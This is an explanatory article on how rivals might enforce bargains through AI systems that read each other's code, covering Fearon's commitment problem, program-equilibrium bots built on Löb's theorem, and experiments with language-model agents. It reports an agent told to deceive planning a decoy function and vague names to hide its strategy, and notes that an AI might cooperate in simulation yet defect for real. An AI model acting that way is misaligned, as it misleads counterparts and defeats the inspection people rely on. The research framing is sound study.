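# Enforceable agreements between rivals through AI systems they can inspect, build together or merge

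## Why can rivals not simply promise, and what might AI change?

Rivals often fail to strike bargains that would leave both of them better off. For example, two states may each pay for weapons that they would give up if the other did the same. Ignorance or bad temper is sometimes the cause, but often both sides see the better bargain and still cannot secure it, because at least one of them would gain by breaking it later. Political scientists and economists call this the commitment problem. Since 2008 a small group of researchers has asked whether artificial intelligence could remove it. An adversary cannot inspect a government's intentions, but the government might let it inspect the code of an AI system that acts on the government's behalf. The two rivals might also build a system together to enforce their agreement.

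### Why a promise changes nothing

The usual model of the commitment problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation studied the game in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the one-shot version, they play only once. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

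| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B. Two players who follow their own interest therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

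If A and B talk beforehand and each promises to cooperate, the payoffs in the table don't change. If B believes A, B still expects 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. If B doubts A, B can still avoid the 0 by defecting. A false promise is also as easy to make as an honest one, so B learns little from hearing one. A fine of more than 2 for defecting would help. Defecting would then earn less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so both players would do best to cooperate. The difficulty is finding someone who can collect the fine.

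Wei Dai, a computer engineer, worked through a case with higher stakes in 2019. Countries A and B both know that A would win a war between them with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine faces and B staying independent on the tenth. This gives the same odds as war and saves each side $1 trillion. But if nobody can enforce the result and B wins the roll, A still has a 0.9 chance of winning a war. It will attack if taking over B is worth more than about $1.1 trillion to it, because 0.9 times that value exceeds the cost of the war. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 from the roll plus 0.1 × 0.9 from the war that follows a lucky roll, or 0.99.

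B can foresee this. If it agrees to roll, it will surrender nine times in ten and fight the same war the tenth time, so if B would rather fight than surrender, it would also rather fight than roll. A cannot buy B out either. B might accept A's rule in return for a payment that makes up for its lost one-in-ten chance, but once A is in charge, it can take the payment back.

### Why rational states fight

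The same puzzle has a long history in the study of war. War destroys things, so both sides should prefer some division of the stakes to fighting over them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) illustrated this with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and the two sides would lose *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> by fighting, measured as shares of the stake, both prefer peace on any terms that give A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Because both lose something by fighting, that range is never empty, at least for leaders who do not enjoy gambling.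 Fearon then asked what could stop rational leaders from settling within it, and found three logically coherent answers.

One obstacle is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a motive to exaggerate both to get better terms. If both players in the $100 game are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. They cannot solve this by telling each other what they know, because neither can distinguish a bluff from an honest report, and a state that explained how it planned to win might no longer be able to win that way.

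Fearon traced preventive war to the commitment problem. In an illustrative version of his multi-period model, two states share a stake that yields 1 a year to whoever holds all of it. Both value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, so holding the whole stake for ever is worth 10. Each state has an even chance of winning a war this year, but from next year A would win nine times in ten. A war costs B 0.5, and the winner keeps the whole stake for ever. An even split for ever would be worth 5 to B, more than the 4.5 it can expect from fighting this year, and A would also prefer that split to fighting this year.

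But A cannot bind itself to the even split. Once it is stronger, it will demand 95 per cent, the most that B would yield without a fight. Even if A handed over the entire stake this year, B would get only 1 now and a total of 0.45 from all later years, so B does better to attack while it can. In Fearon's account, B goes to war because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. Both states in the model understand each other perfectly, so better intelligence or franker diplomacy would not prevent the war.

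Fearon's remaining answer is a stake that nobody can divide, such as a throne with two claimants. He gave it less weight because states can usually add side payments, link one issue to another or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to share out construction contracts. But drawing lots, like Dai's die, settles a dispute only if the loser abides by the result.

### Courts, hostages and repeated dealing

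People keep promises to strangers every day because something enforces those promises, usually a court. A company that breaks a contract expects to pay damages, so its partner can rely on it to keep the contract.

When no court can enforce an agreement, the parties can put up something they would lose by breaking it. Medieval rulers handed over relatives as hostages to guarantee treaties, and tenants leave deposits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a deposit worth more than 2 that a player forfeits by defecting works as well as a fine, but only if the player can rely on the holder's own promise to give it back.

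Repeated dealing can sustain cooperation without a third party. Suppose A and B expect to meet again, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described this strategy in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft. Against such a partner, a defector gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

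Great powers have no higher authority to enforce agreements between them. Some states have created one for themselves. The American states handed control of hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up part of their sovereignty in return for enforced cooperation. But according to *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on AI as an enforcer of agreements, there has never been a global institution that rival powers could trust with the force needed to hold them to their agreements.

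Repeated dealings are a poor substitute for outside enforcement when a single betrayal can destroy the victim. Fearon compared states in this position to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to an open gunfight. Even if they expect to share the town for a long time, neither can threaten to punish a betrayal that would kill him.

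Advanced AI could put states in the gunslingers' position. Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. At present, a state that breaks a treaty risks losing trade and military partners, which makes its promises somewhat credible. But the first state to build superintelligence might gain such a lead that no coalition could punish it for breaking its earlier promises. Delaney puts the chance of this above one half if only one state builds it. A rival that sees this coming has B's reason to strike early, even though both sides might prefer a world in which the winner shared its wealth and left the others alone.

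In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute that the race to build such a system has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that a state that raced ahead would risk an attack by frightened rivals, might lose control of the system, and would give enormous power to the few people who ran the project. If these dangers are serious enough, racing alone is worse than joint restraint, so the lone defector's payoff in the table falls from 5 to below 3, say to 2. Each state then does best by doing what the other does, whether that is racing or holding back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and game theorists also call it a stag hunt. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

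Fear alone can still start the race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It counts the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Reliable knowledge of what the other side is doing would help, so Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in inspection. They doubt that any pledge between states could outweigh a threat to survival.

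Fearon thought two states could easily solve a pure stag hunt by talking. That seems too hopeful for AI. If a government is confident that it can control its own system and ride out its rivals' alarm, the 5 is back in its payoff table, and outsiders can't tell which table it is using. Inspection also has limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an agreement resting on verification may look fragile because a participant could abandon it suddenly, although it is also less exposed to a catastrophic failure on one side. The trust dilemma makes the problem milder, but a state unsure which game its rival is playing would still want enforcement.

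### What AI might change

Discussions of AI and commitment often use three terms. A *principal*, or overseer, is the person, company or state on whose behalf an AI acts and who can correct it. A *corrigible* AI lets its overseer correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Most safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, but corrigibility weakens any promise the AI makes, because an overseer who regrets the bargain can change the AI. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. If one outcome scores 10 and another 0, an even chance of either is worth 5, so the agent will take that chance over a certain 4.

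The most direct proposal is for rivals to inspect each other's AI systems. If A's AI will cooperate exactly when it can see that B's AI will too, and B can confirm this by reading the code, then B can no longer earn the payoff of 5 by defecting. Game theorists call a stable set of such code-reading programs a program equilibrium.

Rivals could also jointly build an enforcer AI, a system that detects, prevents or punishes breaches of their agreement. It would act as the court they lack, and it could examine secrets that neither side would show the other. *Freeing Thucydides* goes as far as describing an AI that controls weapons and comes with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules. Each party would have to watch the construction closely enough to know that nobody had rigged the system, a procedure Dai named secure joint construction.

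The most radical proposal is a merger, in which the two sides replace their AIs with a single agent that pursues an agreed combination of their objectives and receives both sides' resources. Once the transfer is complete, neither original AI remains to break the deal.

All of these require knowing what an AI will do, and that knowledge is still scarce. For instance, a leading state might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), this could make a promise of restraint more credible, but current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and countries still lack the technical means to verify each other's systems.

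These proposals are older than the AI systems they would need. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to work together. They can trade, and pay to negotiate and enforce contracts, or they can merge, and keep paying managers who serve their own interests. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this lasting problem, since each would need to check the new machine only once, while it was being built. By September, Dai (2008) had found a complication, described in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Two agents that are rational by the standard theory may be willing to merge only into an agent that is not. The discussion continued in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, where Dai presented joint construction as a replacement for courts.

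Work on arms control began separately. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how far the record of nuclear weapons could guide the control of AI. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong argued that states have more to gain from an AI treaty than from a nuclear one but would find it harder to police. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, rather than the rare materials and large, recognisable plants needed for nuclear weapons, so checking a treaty would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers". Punishment is also harder, because a state that cheated and secretly reached runaway progress in AI could withstand later sanctions.

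Part of that argument is now out of date. The largest AI projects need data centres that satellites can see, as Delaney observes, though it is still hard to know from a distance what runs inside them. Shulman and Armstrong also thought that early AI systems might make control tractable, because powers that gained a decisive advantage from such systems could then use them to enforce safety rules on everyone. But this gives a rival little reason to let another power gain that advantage.

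About a decade after the first SL4 messages, Vladimir Slepnev, a regular participant in the LessWrong discussions, divided every conflict into two problems. Bargaining settles which outcome the parties will aim for, and enforcement secures that outcome against cheating. In Dai's war, choosing the die and its odds is bargaining, and making A accept a losing roll is enforcement. Slepnev considered bargaining the harder problem, largely because nobody has clearly distinguished a tough offer from extortion. Dai has put more weight on enforcement. Dai pointed out that large companies are full of shirking and infighting that nearly everyone would agree to stop, and that the waste persists because no one could police the agreement. Slepnev expected enforcement to be easy enough for AIs once the parties had settled their terms, and the first mechanism he named was inspecting each other's source code.

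## Can two programs that read each other's code keep a bargain?

In theory they can, even if they meet only once and no court can enforce the bargain. The theory uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player writes a program and submits it without seeing the other player's. Each program then receives the other's source code as input and chooses to cooperate or defect. As in the original game, each player gets 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

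Game theorists call this a program game. Suppose A hands in program *p* and B hands in program *q*. The pair is a program equilibrium if no other program would earn A more against *q*, and no other program would earn B more against *p*. This is the Nash equilibrium, the usual test of stability in game theory, applied to the choice of a program instead of an action. Tennenholtz (2004) gave the definition in *Program Equilibrium*, building on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea of the game itself to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

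In the ordinary game, A's choice cannot affect B's, so A loses nothing by defecting. In a program game, if A swaps a cooperative program for one that defects, B's program receives a different text and can act differently if B wrote it to. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, because neither player gains by cooperating with a program that defects whatever code it reads.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

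The earliest cooperative program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so B's CliqueBot defects. A then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so A has no reason to switch, and neither does B.

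CliqueBot cooperates only if the two programs' texts are identical. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. Two versions in different programming languages also defect against each other. Rivals could therefore use CliqueBot only if they agreed beforehand on every character. A programmer could instead give the program a list of acceptable partners, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) objected in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that somebody would still have to decide in advance which texts belonged on it.

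### Cooperating on a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its action. But if both players use this method, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues used mathematical proofs instead. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs start from Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms are enough to prove statements about what a program will do.

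As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot's owner therefore never gets the 0, and the other player can get at most 3, not the 5.

Two FairBots would also cooperate and earn that 3, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither contains an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs must defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and without a hint all of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that both cooperate, in an unpublished draft.

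Slepnev's proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is that, for any statement P, if the axioms can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they can also prove P itself. Sound axioms therefore cannot prove that sentence for every P, although one might expect them to. If they could prove it for "0 = 1", they could also prove 0 = 1, which is false.

Now let two FairBots meet, perhaps written by different people, and let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

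1. Suppose P has a proof. Then there is also a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, since that is part of P. The first FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.
2. By the same reasoning, the second FairBot finds a proof that the first cooperates, and it cooperates too.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the text of the two programs, and the axioms are strong enough to prove it.
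4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove P.
5. Since a proof exists, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The first two steps look circular because they assume the proof that the argument is meant to deliver. The proof of Löb's theorem resolves this with a sentence that refers to itself. Call the sentence S, and let it read: "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Suppose S had a proof. A machine can check a proof, so there would also be a proof that S has a proof. Combining the two would prove that both programs cooperate, and by step 3 they would then cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, so the reasoning has proved S. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

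A sentence that refers to itself can replace, in a few lines, an endless chain in which A's program proves that B's program proves that A's program proves something, and so on. People who expect the searches to fail usually imagine that a proof must spell out the whole chain, which no finite text could do.

FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, because the argument doesn't depend on how each program is written. Barasz and colleagues showed that FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms differ to some extent.

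A real program cannot search forever, and no procedure can determine in every case whether a proof exists. Critch therefore limited FairBot to examining proofs of at most *k* characters. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot. This limit means step 1 can fail, because a proof may exist but be longer than *k* characters.

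Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that covers this case. Let P(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*. Suppose the axioms can prove, for every *k*, that if P(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then P(*k*) is true. Then they can prove P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The allowance *f*(*k*) has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write *k*. DupocBot's allowance is *k*, which grows much faster. Two DupocBots defect if their limits are very small and cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the two limits differ.

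The time the programs take depends on how they search for a proof. A program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues noted that the programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they first tried the known proof of their own cooperation.

### Cooperating by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to the idea of running the other program and found a small change that makes the process stop. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the program, called ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates without looking at its partner. Otherwise it runs the partner's program, with its own text as the input, and copies the result.

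Suppose two copies meet with ε = 0.1. A's program has a one in ten chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which has the same chance, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after ten steps is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. After a hundred steps it is less than one in 30,000. On average the chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations, which is nine here. It always ends with a program that cooperates immediately, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players' programs cooperate.

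Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. The program's unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round, and its simulation corresponds to the previous round.

If ε is too large, a partner can gain by always defecting, because the program cooperates without looking with probability ε. Such a partner gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. If ε is at most one half, this is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

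A partner that defects only sometimes sets a tighter limit. Suppose it cooperates with probability *q*. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The real run and the simulated run use separate random numbers, so the partner's expected payoff is

3*qc* + (1 − *q*)(1 + 4*c*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

At *q* = 1 this equals 3. If the partner instead defects with a small probability *d*, it gains 2*d*, because it gets 5 instead of 3 whenever it defects. But the simulated partner also defects with probability *d*, so ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*. The partner then gets 0 instead of 3, so it loses 3(1 − ε)*d*. Occasional defection therefore does not raise the partner's payoff if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε is at most one third. Larger departures from full cooperation do not raise it either, because the *q*² term bends the payoff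 curve downwards.

With ε = 0.4, for example, a partner that always defects earns only 2.6, but one that defects one time in six earns about 3.02. The limit depends on the payoffs. When a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, Oesterheld's limit is two thirds.

Within the limit, a smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. The program is never quite as safe as FairBot, because its owner still gets 0 with probability ε against a partner that always defects.

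### Many bargains, and no way to choose

Programs that read each other's code can sustain many outcomes besides equal cooperation. Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which resembles earlier results about repeated games, shows that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that meet two conditions, and no others. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some combination of the players' strategies, including random ones, produces them. They must also give every player at least its guaranteed minimum, the most it can secure when all the others try to hold it down.

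The program behind the theorem is a longer CliqueBot. Every player hands in the same text, which lists each player's part in the bargain and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each program plays its owner's part. If one player's text differs, the others play the strategies that hold that player to its minimum.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guaranteed minimum is 1, because a player whose partner always defects can get no more than that. In an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld described a lopsided bargain in which player A cooperates 60 per cent of the time and B always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B would like better terms, but any other program would trigger the punishment and leave B with 1 at most. The same threat would keep B cooperating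 even if A cooperated only a third of the time, which would give A about 4.3 and B exactly 1.

So the theorem shows that the programs can enforce almost any bargain, but not which one the players should write into them. In Slepnev's terms, mutual reading solves the problem of enforcement but not that of bargaining. If A submits the program for the 60 per cent bargain and B submits one for full cooperation on both sides, both programs punish because their texts differ, and each player gets 1.

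Tennenholtz's construction compares texts, so it is as fragile as CliqueBot. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* whether simulation could secure the same range of bargains more robustly. The original ε-grounded program runs into difficulty with three or more players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is below one half, that average is more than one, and the simulations may multiply for ever. Simulating one partner at random does not always help, because if B's program defects in a simulation run by A's program, A's program cannot determine whether B's cheated first or was punishing a third player's defection.

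Cooper and colleagues let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program simulates the others as though they were at an earlier round of a repeated game, so the depth shrinks each time and the simulations eventually stop. With this shared randomness, simulation can secure any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimum. They proved that simulation without it cannot achieve some of Tennenholtz's bargains. Rivals who wanted the full range of bargains would therefore also need a source of random numbers they all accepted.

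### When different programs meet

Rivals who do not trust each other may not settle on the same program, so it matters whether a program based on proof will cooperate with one based on simulation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that it will. When FairBot meets ε-grounded FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot does too. The claim that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates is again one whose proof would make it true, so Löb's theorem applies and both cooperate. CliqueBot, by contrast, defects against all the others.

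Oesterheld's result also covers two variants of FairBot. One of them, Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. This is easy to prove when the other program is a copy of CIMCIC, because both halves of the implication are then the same statement.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, the other variant, because they disliked that FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot's owner gets 3 in that case but could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test. ε-grounded FairBot would fail it too, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so Oesterheld had to loosen the test to allow a small chance of cooperation.

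Oesterheld is not convinced that exploiting CooperateBot is always wise. A player might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with partners who would cooperate with CooperateBot. The second program would defect against anyone who exploits CooperateBot.

### The order in which programs give the benefit of the doubt

Critch and colleagues also studied DupocBot's opposite, CUPOD or CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two CupodBots with large enough limits defect against each other, while two DupocBots cooperate. This is despite CupodBot looking friendlier, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and staff what two DupocBots would do, around 95 per cent guessed that the bots would defect.

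Both outcomes follow from the same argument, because Löb's theorem applies regardless of which action is better for the players. A program that acts on a proof of cooperation makes that prediction come true, and the same holds for defection.

Critch and colleagues conclude from this that transparency could end cooperation between human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their records to each other while keeping the rule "cooperate unless we are sure that they will defect", each may become sure that the other will defect, and both will defect. The paper recommends that, before revealing how they work, institutions adopt the stricter rule of cooperating only once they know that the other side will. The same advice would apply to rival states about to inspect each other's AI systems.

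Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture for every proof limit, using a fully specified system of axioms.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in the system gives another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the two labels alike. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's and vice versa. The two programs therefore take opposite actions against each other, so exactly one defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must be the one that defects.

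Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from symmetry, but they had no assurance that their proof system treated the labels alike, as the argument requires. Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by building the symmetry into their axioms, so their result holds for that system but not automatically for others.

Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, confirmed the result. The checked proofs total about 159,000 lines, and AI agents wrote most of them. According to Duclaux and colleagues, when the proof limit is large, the owner of the program on the left of the table earns the amount shown against the program at the top, with the payoffs used here.

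| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot in every column, and no program earns more than 3 against it.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. In it, a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". This program defects against CooperateBot, which never defects, although it had seemed that the program would cooperate. Because CooperateBot never defects, the quoted sentence is true only if the program does not cooperate. A proof of the sentence would make the program defect, which would make the sentence true. It follows by Löb's theorem that such a proof exists.

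The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. DBot defects only against programs that would cooperate with DefectBot. DupocBot would defect against DefectBot because it would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove, within its own limit on proof length, that a search with the same limit fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough. PrudentBot depends on a similar check, so it is unclear how well it would work with a limit on proof length.

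### What the theory takes for granted

In a program game, the code each side reads is by definition the code the other side runs. Real rivals would have to verify this. If A can show B a copy of DupocBot and then run DefectBot, B's program will cooperate and A will collect the 5. A could also run DupocBot at first and replace it after B has read it, which the owner of a corrigible AI can always do. Governments have the same motive to lie about their code as about their intentions, so B would need proof that A is running the code B read.

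The theory also assumes that the code is readable. DupocBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove will cooperate. If a program's code is too tangled to analyse, DupocBot won't cooperate with it, even if the program would have cooperated. Modern AI systems are even harder to analyse because their behaviour depends on model weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible.

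Simulation avoids part of this difficulty, because a program can run a neural network without understanding it. Each side must then give the other's program a working copy of its AI, including any secrets it contains. The copy must also behave in the simulation as the AI would in the real interaction. In the program game it does, because it receives the same input in both cases. But an AI that could recognise a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the real interaction.

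Neither program has to be certain that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues considered two programs that each cooperate with probability *q* if they find a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 per cent when *q* is 95 per cent. Each program still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld and the host, Daniel Filan, treated the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent. Filan did not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof.

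## Do AI agents in fact cooperate when they can read each other?

Left to themselves, AI agents rarely cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play this game and three similar ones, and told each model to maximise its own points. Five defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Whether reading each other's code can change this depends first on how well the agents understand code.

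### Predicting cooperation from source code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs, averaging 76 lines each, from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model read one program at a time and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They then ran each program to check the prediction.

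A model might recognise a famous strategy such as tit for tat by its name, without following the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore made a "masked" version of each program, without comments or meaningful class names, and an "obfuscated" version that also gave every variable and function a random name. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly 88 per cent of the time on masked code and 84 per cent on obfuscated code. Mistral Small, a much weaker model, scored 40 per cent on the original code when it had to answer at once, which is worse than chance, and 80 per cent when it could reason step by step first. Programs that used random numbers were harder for the models to predict.

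All twelve models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably score higher. But average accuracy is a poor measure of safety against a rival. Nobody wrote these 239 programs to fool a language model, but a rival who can submit any program could search for one that the model misreads. DupocBot doesn't have this weakness, because it cooperates only when it has a proof.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

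Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents write programs and play against each other. Both agents ran on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and each run consisted of ten matches. Before each match, each agent described its strategy in plain English and then turned it into a Python program. From the second match on, it could first read the program its opponent had used in the previous match. During a match, each program also received the other's current source code.

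In one version, a match was ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used above. In the other, it was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour.

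Every agent was told to maximise its score. The cooperative agents were also told not to deceive or harm their opponents, while the deceptive agents were allowed to mislead opponents through the logic or presentation of their code. The purely self-interested agents had no further instructions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated each experiment ten times.

All three types of agent scored best against cooperative agents. The deceptive and self-interested agents took only moderate advantage of them. Self-interested agents did best in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied with the pairing. Deceptive agents gained little from deception, because they did not score much more than their opponents in either game.

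In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent followed a fixed, greedy rule, and it planned to simulate that rule one move ahead. It also planned to hide the simulation from a casual reader by adding a decoy function named "naive_greedy_move" and using vague names elsewhere. The finished program did simulate the opponent, but it left out the decoy. The opponent could see only the code, not the plan that revealed the agent's intentions.

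The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other between matches, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of past moves. Ten rounds give agents many chances to reciprocate without reading code, so the experiment does not show how much of the cooperation came from reading it.

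Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which a type of agent becomes more common when it earns more than average. In the Coin Game, self-interested agents took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. Open code therefore did not reliably eliminate agents instructed to deceive.

A smaller experiment addressed the fragility of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that would cooperate with similar code, and the programs played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. When both cooperated in one round, both cooperated in the next in 305 of 306 cases. However, the agents' instructions suggested cooperating at first and offered tit for tat as a fallback, so reciprocity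 may again explain much of the result.

### When agents know only part of the truth

The agents in these experiments read short programs. Neural networks have done worse when they had to read each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate, even though they were transparent to each other.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that for two networks to read each other in full, at least one must take in a network as large as itself, but successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs. They instead gave each agent a single number that measured how different the two agents were.

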